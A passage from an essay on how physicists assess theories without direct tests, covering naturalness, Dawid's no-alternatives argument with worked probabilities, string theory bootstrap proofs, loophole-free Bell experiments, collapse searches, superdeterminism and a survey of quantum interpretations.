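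Profumo answers Hossenfelder by separating three ideas called naturalness. One concerns symmetry. If electrons had no mass, the theory would have an additional symmetry, so any correction to the electron's mass is proportional to the mass itself. A small mass then stays small without adjustment. Another, which Profumo takes from the philosopher Porter Williams, is that what happens at low energies should not depend on the details of what happens at much higher ones. Physicists have good grounds for expecting this, because their theories usually behave that way. Williams sees the missing particles as evidence against a structural feature of those theories, which is a more serious problem than a disappointed aesthetic preference.

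The remaining idea is to measure fine adjustment with a number, such as the 64 in the example above (a change of 64 percent for every 1 percent). Profumo considers this the weakest of the three because the number depends on which quantities we treat as basic. If we treat the Higgs boson's mass as basic instead of calculating it from two terms, the number falls to 1, although nothing about the world has changed.

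Critics also object that it makes no sense to call a parameter's value improbable, since nobody drew it at random. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that fine-tuning arguments do not require randomness in nature, because probabilities can describe our uncertainty instead. This answers the objection, but the result then depends on our prior over the possible values, and we have no theory for choosing it.

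Profumo is right that refuting an appeal to beauty does not refute all three ideas. The expectation that failed at the collider was a reasonable extrapolation from theories that had worked, and McAllister thinks scientists acquire their tastes in the same way. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980-2000* now favours exploring a different kind of explanation, in which the Higgs boson's mass varies from one universe to another and we live in one where it allows life. This explanation would not need new particles near the Higgs boson's mass, but it would be much harder to test than a hypothesis that predicts particles physicists could look for.

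### Reasons to work on a theory

Even if virtues are poor evidence, they may be good reasons to work on a theory. Wells considers the set of all theories that agree with every observation for at least one choice of their parameters. In fundamental physics this set is enormous. Only an observation or the discovery of a contradiction can remove a theory from it, so a theory that needs extremely fine adjustment of its parameters stays in as long as it fits. But naturalness and simplicity can affect which of these theories researchers choose to investigate, as can practical considerations such as how easy a theory is to test and how many other people are already working on it.

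A theory can deserve this attention long before there is good reason to believe it. *Scientific Promise* (2026) describes Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer's proposal that accepting a theory requires it to be coherent now, while pursuing it requires only that it could become coherent. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift met the second standard in the early twentieth century. It connected many separate facts, although nobody could yet explain convincingly what moved the continents.

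*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that four "ugly" models in particle physics are worth pursuing even though they lack the traditional virtues. Theories about energies no collider can reach are unlikely to make much empirical progress, so physicists have had to judge their promise by other criteria.

For the same reason, it is harder to justify pursuing a hypothesis that nobody can test. Wells notes that physicists seldom reward debates about whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, since there is little prospect of an experiment that would settle the question. But questions that seem untestable can become testable. In the 1960s John Bell showed that a large class of theories, in which hidden properties of particles determine the results of measurements, must obey an inequality that quantum mechanics violates. Experimenters later measured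 violations of the inequality, ruling out theories that many physicists had considered a matter for philosophers.

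## Lack of rivals and the success of related theories

Some physicists both pursue a theory that nobody can test and think it is probably right. String theory is the main example. Wolchover (2026) writes in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* that the typical high-energy theorist in a prestigious department thinks it has a good chance of being at least partly correct. Yet nobody has detected a string, and Caltech's *String Theory Emerges from "Almost Nothing"* estimates that a proper test would need a particle collider the size of a galaxy.

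Richard Dawid, a physicist who became a philosopher, argues that meta-empirical evidence could justify this confidence. Such evidence consists of observations about the research process rather than about the things the theory describes. For example, string theory makes no prediction about whether physicists will think of a rival to it, but Dawid thinks their failure to do so counts in its favour. He called such evidence "non-empirical" in earlier papers, which is confusing because it still comes from observation.

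### Three arguments from the research process

Dawid makes three arguments, which he summarises in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017):

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the same problem, and have found none.
- **Unexpected explanations.** A theory that scientists developed to solve one problem turns out to solve others.
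- **Track record.** Similar theories in the same field have tended to pass their tests.

In each case he argues that the observation is more likely if only a few possible theories fit the existing data and meet the field's other requirements. If so, searches for alternatives will usually fail, and the theories scientists do find will usually be right. A theory is also more likely to solve problems it wasn't designed for. If a field has ten unsolved problems and only two possible theories, which solve all ten between them, the theories must solve at least five each on average. If hundreds of theories were possible, one that scientists designed for a single problem might well solve nothing else.

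String theory has produced several surprises of this kind. It grew out of a formula that Gabriele Veneziano found in 1968 for the behaviour of particles called hadrons. In 1974 John Schwarz and Joël Scherk realised that the theory included gravity, which had not interested them before. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa built a model of a black hole in string theory and counted the ways its parts could be arranged. The count gave the same formula for the black hole's entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived from thermodynamics in the 1970s. The agreement is impressive, but it is between two calculations, since nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

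Dawid gives much less weight to beauty and gut feeling. Nobody can measure them, and people who judge a theory right because it is beautiful are not relying on any observation of the outside world.

He also concedes that none of his three arguments is worth much alone. Scientists may fail to find a rival theory because they are not clever enough. A good record is irrelevant if the new theory is unlike the old ones. And a theory may explain several things because those things are connected in some deeper way that has nothing to do with the theory. But he thinks the arguments can make up for each other's weaknesses. For instance, if physicists regularly overlooked good alternatives, the theories they settled on would not have passed so many tests.

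### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that a failed search can make a theory more probable. Their model has four variables:

- Y is the number of alternatives, meaning other theories that meet the field's requirements, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments.
- D is the difficulty of the problem, which also covers how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.
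- F is the failure to find an alternative.
- T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. If we already know how many alternatives exist, learning that the search failed tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem.
3. More alternatives never make failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
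4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. There are at least two numbers of alternatives that we consider possible, and the larger of them makes adequacy less likely and, for at least one level of difficulty, failure less likely too.

Suppose a physicist thinks a theory has either no alternatives, with probability 0.2, or ten, with probability 0.8. The theory is adequate with probability 0.9 if there are none and 0.1 if there are ten. A search for alternatives is certain to fail if there are none and has a 0.5 chance of failing if there are ten. Before the search, the probability that the theory is adequate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26. The probability that the search fails is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If it fails, the probability that there are no alternatives rises to 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the probability that the theory is adequate rises to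 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.37.

When only two numbers of alternatives are possible, as here, the size of the increase is

P(T | F) − P(T) = y₀ × y₁₀ × (t₀ − t₁₀) × (f₀ − f₁₀) / P(F)

where y is the probability of each number of alternatives, t the probability that the theory is adequate given that number, and f the probability that the search fails given that number. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.107. The assumptions make every factor positive, so the probability always goes up. But if any factor on the top line is tiny, so is the increase. If a search would fail 95 percent of the time even with ten alternatives to find, its failure raises the probability only from 0.26 to 0.27.

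A failed search is also evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose the 0.5 in the example is an average over two equally likely cases. When there are ten alternatives to find, a search fails 5 percent of the time if the problem is manageable and 95 percent of the time if it is very hard. A failed search then raises the probability that the problem is very hard from 0.5 to 0.8, but raises the probability that there are no alternatives only from 0.2 to 0.33. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support the claim that the problem is hard more than it supports the theory.

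Hard problems may well have fewer solutions, which would violate the assumption that number and difficulty are independent. Frederik Herzberg showed in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) that the theorem does not need this assumption. The theorem also allows for the possibility that the number of alternatives is infinite, as long as we are not certain of it.

The theorem is about empirical adequacy rather than truth, because idle additions like absolute velocity would give every theory infinitely many rivals. Dawid and colleagues therefore count theories with the same predictions as one theory, so a failed search for rivals gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. Dawid's later paper is about viability, which is a weaker condition still. A theory is viable if it agrees with all the data anyone could collect within a certain range, such as up to a certain energy.

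### Objections and replies

Tushar Menon argued in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the theorem is inadequate for Dawid's purposes because it does not guarantee more than a negligible increase. Menon thought a large increase would require implausible prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that the required priors are plausible in a successful research field.

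In the example, if the field's successes justify a probability of 0.6 that there are no alternatives, the theory's probability starts at 0.58, and a failed search for alternatives raises it to 0.70. If the search would have failed 95 percent of the time even if alternatives existed, the probability rises only to 0.59. The theory ends up fairly probable in both cases, but mostly because of the field's record, so the result depends heavily on whether that record is relevant.

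One objection is that the track record of related theories adds nothing. When a new theory grows out of an older one, the older theory's successful predictions already support whatever the two have in common, so counting them again as a "track record" would be a mistake. This is a good objection to using the record to support the new theory's content. But the record also includes how often scientists thought a theory had no rivals and turned out to be wrong, which is not part of the older theory's predictions.

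Another objection, from van Basshuysen's *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument* (2015), is that an empiricist has no reason to assume that a theory is less likely to be adequate if it has more alternatives. Dawid and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that scientists are less likely to have found the right theory if many wrong ones also fit the data. Van Basshuysen answers that this defence treats scientists' choice of the theory as evidence for it, which is the kind of evidence the theorem was meant to justify. One could instead give every alternative an equal probability, but it is hard to see why we should do that for theories we know nothing about.

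Van Basshuysen also offers a less convincing counterexample. Ten hypotheses have a probability of 0.1 each, and the first five imply some background claim. If we rule out the first hypothesis, the other nine should rise to 0.11 each. Van Basshuysen then lowers the four remaining hypotheses that imply the background claim to just under 0.1, because the claim has become less probable. But it became less probable only because we ruled out the first hypothesis, so lowering them counts the same fact twice.

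Dawid's best answer to empiricists is that they rely on the same kind of reasoning themselves. He gives an example in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal *Inference*. In the late 1990s two groups of astronomers measured the brightness of distant exploding stars and concluded that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Nobody doubted the measurements, but it took several years to rule out other explanations or make them look unlikely. Even then, physicists had to infer from the lack of any convincing alternative that there probably was none. The example shows that empiricists cannot reject such inferences altogether, but it leaves open how reliable they are when there are no measurements to go with them.

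In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), the physicist Carlo Rovelli objects to Dawid's use of the word "confirmation". He grants that theorists have always trusted theories before testing them. Einstein, for example, believed general relativity before anyone had seen the sun bend starlight. But Rovelli thinks such preliminary appraisals are quite different from establishing a theory, which only empirical evidence can do. People entrust their lives to Newton's mechanics every day, but no sensible person would do the same with a prediction of string theory. He also complains that some string theorists were happy to let people take "confirmation" in its everyday sense instead of the Bayesian one.

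Dawid agrees that meta-empirical evidence has never been conclusive in any field and does not expect it to become so in physics. The disagreement is therefore about how far it falls short of being conclusive.

Rovelli also points out that a theory only ever lacks alternatives under certain assumptions. Supporters of loop quantum gravity, a rival theory of quantum gravity to which Rovelli has contributed, also call their theory the only game in town. String theorists can reply that it is less ambitious than the theory they want, which would cover gravity and all the other forces. But nature may not meet their requirements. In the example, a physicist who doubts these requirements might lower the probability that the theory is adequate, given that it has no alternatives, from 0.9 to 0.5. The failed search for alternatives would then raise the overall probability that the theory is adequate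 only from 0.18 to 0.23.

### The Higgs mechanism before 2012

Dawid's favourite example of success is the Higgs mechanism, in which particles acquire mass from a field that fills all of space. Long before the Large Hadron Collider produced a Higgs boson in 2012, most particle physicists were confident that something like it existed. In Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, Dawid explains this confidence by the arguments described above. Without the mechanism, the Standard Model could not explain the masses of particles, and physicists knew of no other satisfactory explanation. The Standard Model had also started out as the only available solution to a technical problem, and had then passed its tests. Physicists were not confident about the details, such as whether there was one Higgs particle or several, or whether it was made of smaller parts.

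Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and long-standing critic of string theory, finds the example hard to take seriously. He argues in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* (2014) that the Standard Model had passed a huge number of precise tests before 2012, which gave a great deal of indirect evidence for the Higgs. He adds that there were plenty of alternatives, such as technicolor and supersymmetry, but all were more complicated and lacked evidence.

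His point about alternatives depends on how one counts them. Supersymmetric theories also contain Higgs particles, so they are rivals only to the simplest version of the mechanism. His point about indirect evidence is more damaging. Physicists also had strong ordinary evidence, so the discovery of the Higgs boson does not show how much they should have relied on the lack of alternatives. The discovery is also only one case, and Dawid chose it knowing how it had turned out. A fair test would include every theory that physicists trusted because they could think of no alternative. Dawid accepts the principle, since he says that the result of testing any such theory also counts for or against this way of reasoning.

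String theory is much harder to test than the Higgs mechanism was. A collider could produce Higgs bosons, but the characteristic effects of strings may appear only at energies corresponding to about 10¹⁹ proton masses. Huggett (2014), reviewing Dawid's book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, asks whether string theory still belongs to the tradition that produced the Standard Model. If its methods have changed too much, the record of that tradition is little guide to string theory's prospects. Dawid calls this question particularly tricky. He cites string theory's unexpected explanations as evidence that physicists understand the new territory well enough for the record to apply.

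### The case for and against string theory

String theorists point to the theory's account of gravity and black holes, and also to a result that Schwarz and Michael Green obtained in 1984. Theories that distinguish particles from their mirror images, as nature does, are prone to mathematical inconsistencies called anomalies. Schwarz and Green calculated that in string theory the terms that would cause these anomalies cancel. Wolchover adds that no other theory compatible with both quantum mechanics and general relativity has worked well enough to allow such explicit calculations.

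Critics reply that string theory requires ten dimensions, six of which must be curled up too small to see. There are at least 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to curl them up, each giving a universe with different properties, and nobody knows how to find the one that matches ours. Rovelli recalls that string theorists once hoped to calculate all the parameters of the Standard Model from first principles, but they have not done so. They also predicted a negative cosmological constant, departures from Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, and black holes and supersymmetric particles at the Large Hadron Collider. None of this came true. The theory is flexible enough to accommodate these failures, but they should still lower a Bayesian's confidence in it if successes would have raised that confidence.

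String theory may be more testable than both sides have assumed. In August 2026, King's College London announced in *String theory finally testable with power of AI* that physicists there and elsewhere had used a popular candidate for dark matter to test the theory's extra dimensions. But these dimensions can be curled up in so many ways that a test excluding some of them would still leave many others.

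Dawid has become more cautious about the prospects for completing string theory. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, he writes that string theorists in the 1990s were far too optimistic about this. Decades of intense work have not come close to a full formulation, and progress towards one has slowed. But he thinks the arguments that the theory is viable look no weaker than they did 25 years ago.

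This seems too generous. The slow progress suggests that the problem is extremely hard, and on Dawid's own model, the harder the problem, the weaker the evidence from a failed search for alternatives. If physicists cannot complete the theory they have worked on for half a century, they could easily have missed another one. Woit's post *The Chronic Incompleteness of String Theory* also treats the lack of a complete theory as an increasingly serious problem.

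None of this makes it unreasonable to work on string theory. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, treats the dispute as a question of which theories deserve pursuit, and Dawid reports that string theorists now tend to defend their work on those grounds. Dawid considers that defense incomplete, because one of the best reasons to work on a theory is that it may well be right.

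### Deriving string theory from general principles

A failed search leaves open the possibility that someone will find an alternative tomorrow. A proof that no alternative exists would be much stronger, and physicists have recently proved several results of this kind. They use a method called bootstrapping, in which they write down general principles and work out which formulas for particle collisions satisfy them all. In suitable units, Veneziano's formula is

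A(s, t) = Γ(−s)Γ(−t) / Γ(−s − t)

Here s is the square of the collision energy, t measures the momentum the particles exchange, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers other than integers. The formula becomes infinite when s is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each of these values is the squared mass of particles that the collision can produce. Near s = n, the formula's value is proportional to (t + 1)(t + 2)…(t + n)/n!, which is zero when t is any integer from −1 to −n.

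Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, proved that some such zeros must appear in any formula that is consistent with relativity and the rules of probability, at least in the "tree-level" approximation, which ignores the more complicated ways particles can interact. The more quickly collisions die away at high energy, the more zeros there must be. They then added two assumptions. The first, ultrasoftness, is that collisions die away faster than any power of the energy, which requires infinitely many zeros. The second, minimal zeros, is that the formula has only the required zeros. Only Veneziano's formula and its counterpart for closed strings satisfy both.

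Physicists already knew that strings are ultrasoft, and Woit called it "sophistry" to derive string theory from this property. The charge is harsh, because other ultrasoft formulas might have satisfied the same assumptions, and none did. The assumption of minimal zeros is harder to defend. Cheung and colleagues admit that extra zeros would not make a formula inconsistent, and describe Veneziano's as the "simplest consistent amplitude". They are therefore relying on a preference for simplicity, without independent evidence that nature is simple in this way.

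Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, assumed much less about high energies. They started with a theory of particles without gravity that has the most supersymmetry possible. Such a theory normally has many adjustable coefficients, which describe how unknown high-energy physics affects collisions at low energy. They found that supersymmetry relates these coefficients to each other. For example, one must equal two fifths of the square of another (in units where the strength of the basic force is 1). In string theory these two coefficients are π⁴/90 and π²/6, which satisfy this relation exactly. When they combined these relations with standard requirements, their numerical results converged towards Veneziano's formula.

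They also had to assume that collisions involving six particles of a certain type look the same in a mirror. Not every consistent theory satisfies this condition. They name a supersymmetric theory without strings that violates it, so their conclusion does not apply to that theory.

In October 2026, Huang, Wan and colleagues turned the numerical evidence into a proof in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*. An earlier proof, *Analytic Bootstrap of the Veneziano Amplitude* (2026), had relied on "stringy input", a property borrowed from string theory. Huang and colleagues derived such properties from supersymmetry and the mirror condition, though they still needed some technical assumptions about high energies. The result is weaker when gravity is included, because another formula also satisfies the equations. This formula describes particles that all have the same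 mass but infinitely many different spins. To exclude it, they had to assume that the lightest massive particles have only finitely many spins. This additional assumption is reasonable because, as Cheung and colleagues point out, an infinite set of spins at one mass would describe an object of unlimited size. Nobody yet knows which of the remaining formulas can be extended to collisions among more particles.

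A valid proof's conclusion is at least as probable as its assumptions taken together. Suppose someone accepts the basic principles and the tree-level approximation, gives ultrasoftness a probability of 0.5, and gives minimal zeros a probability of 0.3 if ultrasoftness holds. That person must give the string formulas a probability of at least 0.15. The proofs from maximal supersymmetry set no such minimum for our universe, because the particles we know do not have that much symmetry. Pedro Vieira, who co-wrote one of the first papers to bootstrap part of string theory, told Wolchover that something similar probably holds for real particles, but that it may be impossible to prove.

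All these derivations also assume that it makes sense to describe particles colliding in flat space at the highest energies. The physicist Astrid Eichhorn doubts this, because space and time may fluctuate so violently at very short distances that nothing resembles a flat background. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, replies that any complete theory of quantum gravity should still predict what happens when particles collide in flat space. That is reasonable, but a theory could do so and violate one of the other assumptions. Hirosi Ooguri, a string theorist at Caltech, thinks the proofs are also useful for this reason, since anyone who wants an alternative to string theory can now ask which assumption to give up.

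## Experiments that bear on hidden mechanisms indirectly

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that certain assumptions about hidden mechanisms imply a limit that physicists can measure, whereas the recent proofs about string theory lead from their assumptions to a formula that nobody can yet measure. If experimental results exceed Bell's limit, at least one of his assumptions is false, and so is every theory that makes them all, including theories nobody has thought of.

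The theorem concerns entangled particles, which give correlated results when measured, however far apart they are. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that such particles must have properties that quantum mechanics leaves out. If you find a left-hand glove in your pocket, you know that the one at home is right-handed, because each glove had its shape all along. On this view, the particles' correlations likewise have an ordinary common cause in their shared source.

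### A limit on pre-set results

In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt gave the theorem the form that experimenters often use, known as the CHSH inequality. A source sends one particle of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob. Each of them chooses between two measurements, and every measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose the particles carry pre-set results, x₀ and x₁ for Alice's two measurements and y₀ and y₁ for Bob's. For each pair, consider the quantity

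s = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁)

If y₀ and y₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2, and if they differ, the reverse is true. Either way, s is +2 or −2. Alice and Bob cannot find s for any single pair, because each makes only one measurement on it. But they can average each product over the pairs for which they happened to choose that combination of measurements. Adding the first three averages and subtracting the fourth gives a number S, which should not exceed 2 except by chance.

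The derivation assumes locality, meaning that Alice's result does not depend on what Bob chooses to measure. It also assumes measurement independence, meaning that their choices are unrelated to the hidden properties. Otherwise, the pairs measured in one way might not be representative of the rest. If the hidden state fixes only the probabilities of the results on each side, rather than the results themselves, we can replace the x's and y's with averages between −1 and 1, and s still lies between −2 and 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell’s Theorem* (2004) stresses that the proof assumes nothing about what the hidden state is like. The theorem therefore avoids van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection, which applies when people choose the best theory from a list.

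Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value. For two electrons in a suitable entangled state, the average product of the results is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the directions in which Alice and Bob measure spin. Suppose Alice measures at 0° or 90° and Bob at −135° or 135°. In three of the four combinations, the directions are 135° apart and the average is about 0.707. In the fourth, they are 45° apart and the average is about −0.707. S subtracts the fourth average, so it comes to 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83. The exact value, 2√2, is the largest that any quantum state can give.

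### The experiments of 2015

Physicists have measured violations of Bell's inequalities since the 1970s, but every experiment before 2015 had a loophole. In some, a signal no faster than light could have carried information about the measurement on one particle to the other. In others, the detectors missed many particles. If a particle's chance of being detected depended on the measurement, the detected pairs could violate an inequality even if the full set of pairs did not.

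Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once. They used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart on the Delft university campus, and chose each measurement and recorded its result in less than the 4.27 microseconds light takes to cover that distance. In 220 hours they completed 245 trials and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. They had used quantum mechanics and separate tests of their equipment to predict a value of about 2.30. The probability of a violation this large under a local theory was at most 0.039, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

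Two groups using photons followed within three months, as *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) recounts. Photons are easily lost, so these groups used a version of the inequality that treats "no detection" as one of the two possible results. Quantum mechanics can violate this version only if the experimenters detect more than two thirds of the photons. Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues (2015), in *Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, detected over three quarters in Vienna. The quantity they measured cannot exceed zero in a local theory, and they found 0.00000727. The value was small partly because only about 1 laser pulse in 300 produced a pair of photons. But over about 3.5 billion trials, the probability of such a result under a local theory was at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology in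 Colorado, Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues (2015), in *A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, obtained a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ for their own result under a local theory.

Giustina and colleagues observe that when probabilities are this small, human error or faulty apparatus is a greater worry than chance. The agreement between experiments on electrons and photons in three laboratories makes either unlikely, much as agreement between different methods supported Perrin's count of molecules. But the three experiments were not fully independent, because they all used random number generators from the same institute near Barcelona.

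### What the experiments leave open

The experiments refute a combination of assumptions, so a theory can still fit the results if at least one of those assumptions is false in that theory. Four kinds of theory meet this condition in different ways.

| Theory | Hidden mechanism | Assumption it violates | Predictions different from standard quantum mechanics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohm's theory | A wave guides particles that always have definite positions | Locality | No |
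| Many worlds | Every possible result occurs, each in its own branch | Each measurement has a single result | Not in practice |
| Physical collapse | A random process leaves large objects in one place | Locality | Yes |
| Superdeterminism | Hidden properties are correlated with the experimenters' choices | Measurement independence | Depends on the version |

In Bohm's theory, an event in one place can instantly affect a particle far away, although nobody can use this to send a message. The theory reproduces the predictions of standard quantum mechanics as long as the particles' starting positions have the usual quantum probabilities. In 2025 a group that had measured the speed of particles tunnelling through a barrier argued that the speed did not fit Bohm's theory. But if the result really conflicted with Bohm's theory, it would also conflict with standard quantum mechanics, so it seems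 more likely that the group derived the wrong prediction from Bohm's theory.

Many worlds differs from collapse in principle. If collapse is a real event, nobody can undo it, while in many worlds someone could reverse a measurement by erasing every trace of it, and the branches would recombine. Nobody can do this with an object as large as a detector. For now, any result physicists can obtain is equally likely under many worlds and Bohm's theory, so it doesn't change their relative odds. Comparing the lengths of their programs, as Solomonoff's prior would require, has not settled which theory is more probable either.

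### The search for collapse

Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a superposition, a state that combines several positions, yet we always find it in one place when we look. Collapse theories add a random process that puts the particle in one place whether or not anyone looks. In the version that GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, a single particle collapses about once in 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. In an object made of 10²³ particles there are about ten million collapses a second, and any one of them fixes the position of the whole object. The theory's predictions therefore match those of quantum mechanics for single atoms but not for large objects.

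Nobody can yet put a cat-sized object into a superposition to see whether it collapses, so physicists look for a side effect of collapse. Collapse should jostle particles slightly, which would make charged particles emit radiation. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) looked for X-rays produced this way in a dark matter detector containing several tonnes of liquid xenon, and found no sign of them. Their result is the first to exclude the parameter values originally proposed for the main successor to the 1986 theory.

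Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose independently proposed that gravity causes collapse. Their theory includes a length, R₀, that sets how sharply it locates a particle's mass, and Diósi's equations predict radiation proportional to 1/R₀³. A natural choice for R₀ is the distance over which an atomic nucleus spreads, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in a cold germanium crystal. In 2021 physicists reported a 62-day search with a germanium detector in the same underground laboratory. With the natural value, their formula implies about 144,000 extra events. They recorded 576 events and expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. The xenon detector has since raised the lower limit on R₀ to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about 90 times the natural value.

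This did not refute gravity-related collapse, although people have sometimes summarised it that way. In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), who include Diósi and others who carried out the search, explain why. Penrose proposed only how long a superposition should last, without any equation for how it ends. That proposal implies no radiation, so the searches did not test it. Diósi's equations would also still fit the data with a larger R₀.

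The searches also assume that the jostling is equally strong at all frequencies. If it is weaker at high frequencies, the predicted X-rays largely disappear. Radiation searches limit the collapse rate to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per second, but *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics* (2026) describes such limits as "easily evaded" in this way. The paper proposes an ultracold-gas experiment that would not depend on high frequencies but could detect only rates above about 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per second, 180,000 times the original estimate.

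The assumption about frequencies is auxiliary, so defenders of collapse can give it up, as Duhem would have expected. Curceanu and colleagues insist that anyone who does so must say exactly how the jostling varies with frequency, so that other experiments can test the new version. Defenders also cannot keep increasing R₀, because a larger value makes collapse slower. Aprile and colleagues cite an estimate that R₀ must be below about 10⁻⁷ metres for objects a hundredth of a millimetre across to collapse before a human eye could notice the superposition. Physicists could therefore rule out the remaining values of R₀ by raising the lower limit and lowering the upper one.

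### Superdeterminism

A superdeterminist keeps locality by claiming that the choice of measurement is correlated with the particles' hidden properties. Shalm and colleagues concede that no experiment can close this loophole completely, because everything in both laboratories shares a past. Experimenters can only make the required correlation stranger. In Vienna, random number generators chose each measurement before any signal from the photons' creation could reach them, so the hidden properties would have had to exist earlier and influence the generators too. Experimenters could also use light from distant cosmic sources to make the choices, and the correlation would then have to be billions of years old.

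The philosopher Tim Maudlin compares this to a defence of tobacco. Suppose researchers randomly assign animals to smoke or not, and more of the smokers get cancer. An apologist could say that the random procedure happened to pick as smokers the animals that were going to get cancer anyway. If that reply were acceptable, no randomised trial could show anything.

Superdeterminists answer that the correlation involves only the variables of an ultimate theory, not everyday properties like an animal's health. Nobody has produced such a theory. Cafiero, Molinari and Hance (2026), in *The Burden of Fundamentality*, object that the answer assumes what needs to be shown. A theory counts as fundamental by meeting standards such as making predictions at all scales and not being ad hoc. The superdeterminists they criticise instead argue that their theory cannot be ad hoc because it is fundamental.

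The physicist Tim Palmer's Invariant Set Theory does try to supply one. It describes the universe as evolving on a fractal set of possible states, so some combinations of measurement and hidden property never occur. Cafiero and colleagues call its metaphysics confused. They argue that the theory treats the whole universe as more basic than its parts, but "part" has no clear meaning when the whole is not in space or time. This seems the weaker of their two criticisms, since they acknowledge that philosophers have defined parts without reference to space, and that loop quantum gravity also describes a basic reality outside ordinary spacetime.

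They accept that some form of superdeterminism could be true but question whether anyone has a reason to believe it. Bayesian reasoning also gives grounds for doubt. If the choices can be correlated with hidden properties in any way, S could be anything up to 4. Unless a superdeterminist can derive the quantum limit of 2.83, results that stay within that limit support the theory less than they would support one that predicts it.

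### What physicists believe

*Nature* surveyed physicists about these theories in 2025 (Gibney, 2025, *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*). It emailed more than 15,000 researchers, and 1,101 said which interpretation they thought best. The Copenhagen interpretation in the table goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg and holds that particles have no definite properties until someone measures them. In information-based approaches, quantum states describe what we know rather than what exists.

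| Interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Information-based approaches | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
| Bohm's theory | 7% |
| Physical collapse | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics | 4% |
| Superdeterminism | 1% or less |

Most of the others gave an answer of their own or chose none. People who had worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics were the least likely to favour Copenhagen, at 20 percent. Copenhagen's supporters disagreed about the wavefunction, which describes a quantum state. Of them, 29 percent thought it represents something real, while 63 percent thought it was only information. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that 31 percent of respondents said an unobserved electron passes through both of two slits, 14 percent said it doesn't, and 48 percent called the question meaningless.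 According to CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025), views are diverse in every generation, so younger physicists show little sign of converging on an answer.

Only about 7 percent of the people *Nature* emailed responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the disagreement is too wide to result only from who replied. These physicists use the same equations and know the same experiments. As Kuhn would have predicted, they weigh the theories' drawbacks differently, and some would rather accept countless worlds than influences at a distance.

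Only 24 percent were confident that their favoured interpretation was correct. The rest considered it adequate, merely useful, or the best they knew of. Many physicists therefore seem to accept quantum mechanics in roughly van Fraassen's sense, without believing any account of what lies behind it. Still, 58 percent expected experiments to help decide between the interpretations.

### Experiments on a stand-in

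When physicists cannot experiment on something, they sometimes experiment on something else that obeys the same equations. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should glow faintly. A black hole with the mass of the sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than the 2.7-degree radiation that fills space, so nobody can detect the glow. The calculation is also open to doubt, because if we trace the radiation back to the black hole's edge, its wavelength becomes so short that known physics may no longer apply.

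William Unruh pointed out in 1981 that a flowing fluid can trap sound the way a black hole traps light. If a river speeds up until it flows faster than sound travels in water, no sound from beyond that point can get back upstream. Near that point, sound waves obey the same equation as light near a black hole. Hawking's reasoning therefore implies that the fluid should emit a faint hiss, made of pairs of sound waves in which one wave escapes and the other is swept away.

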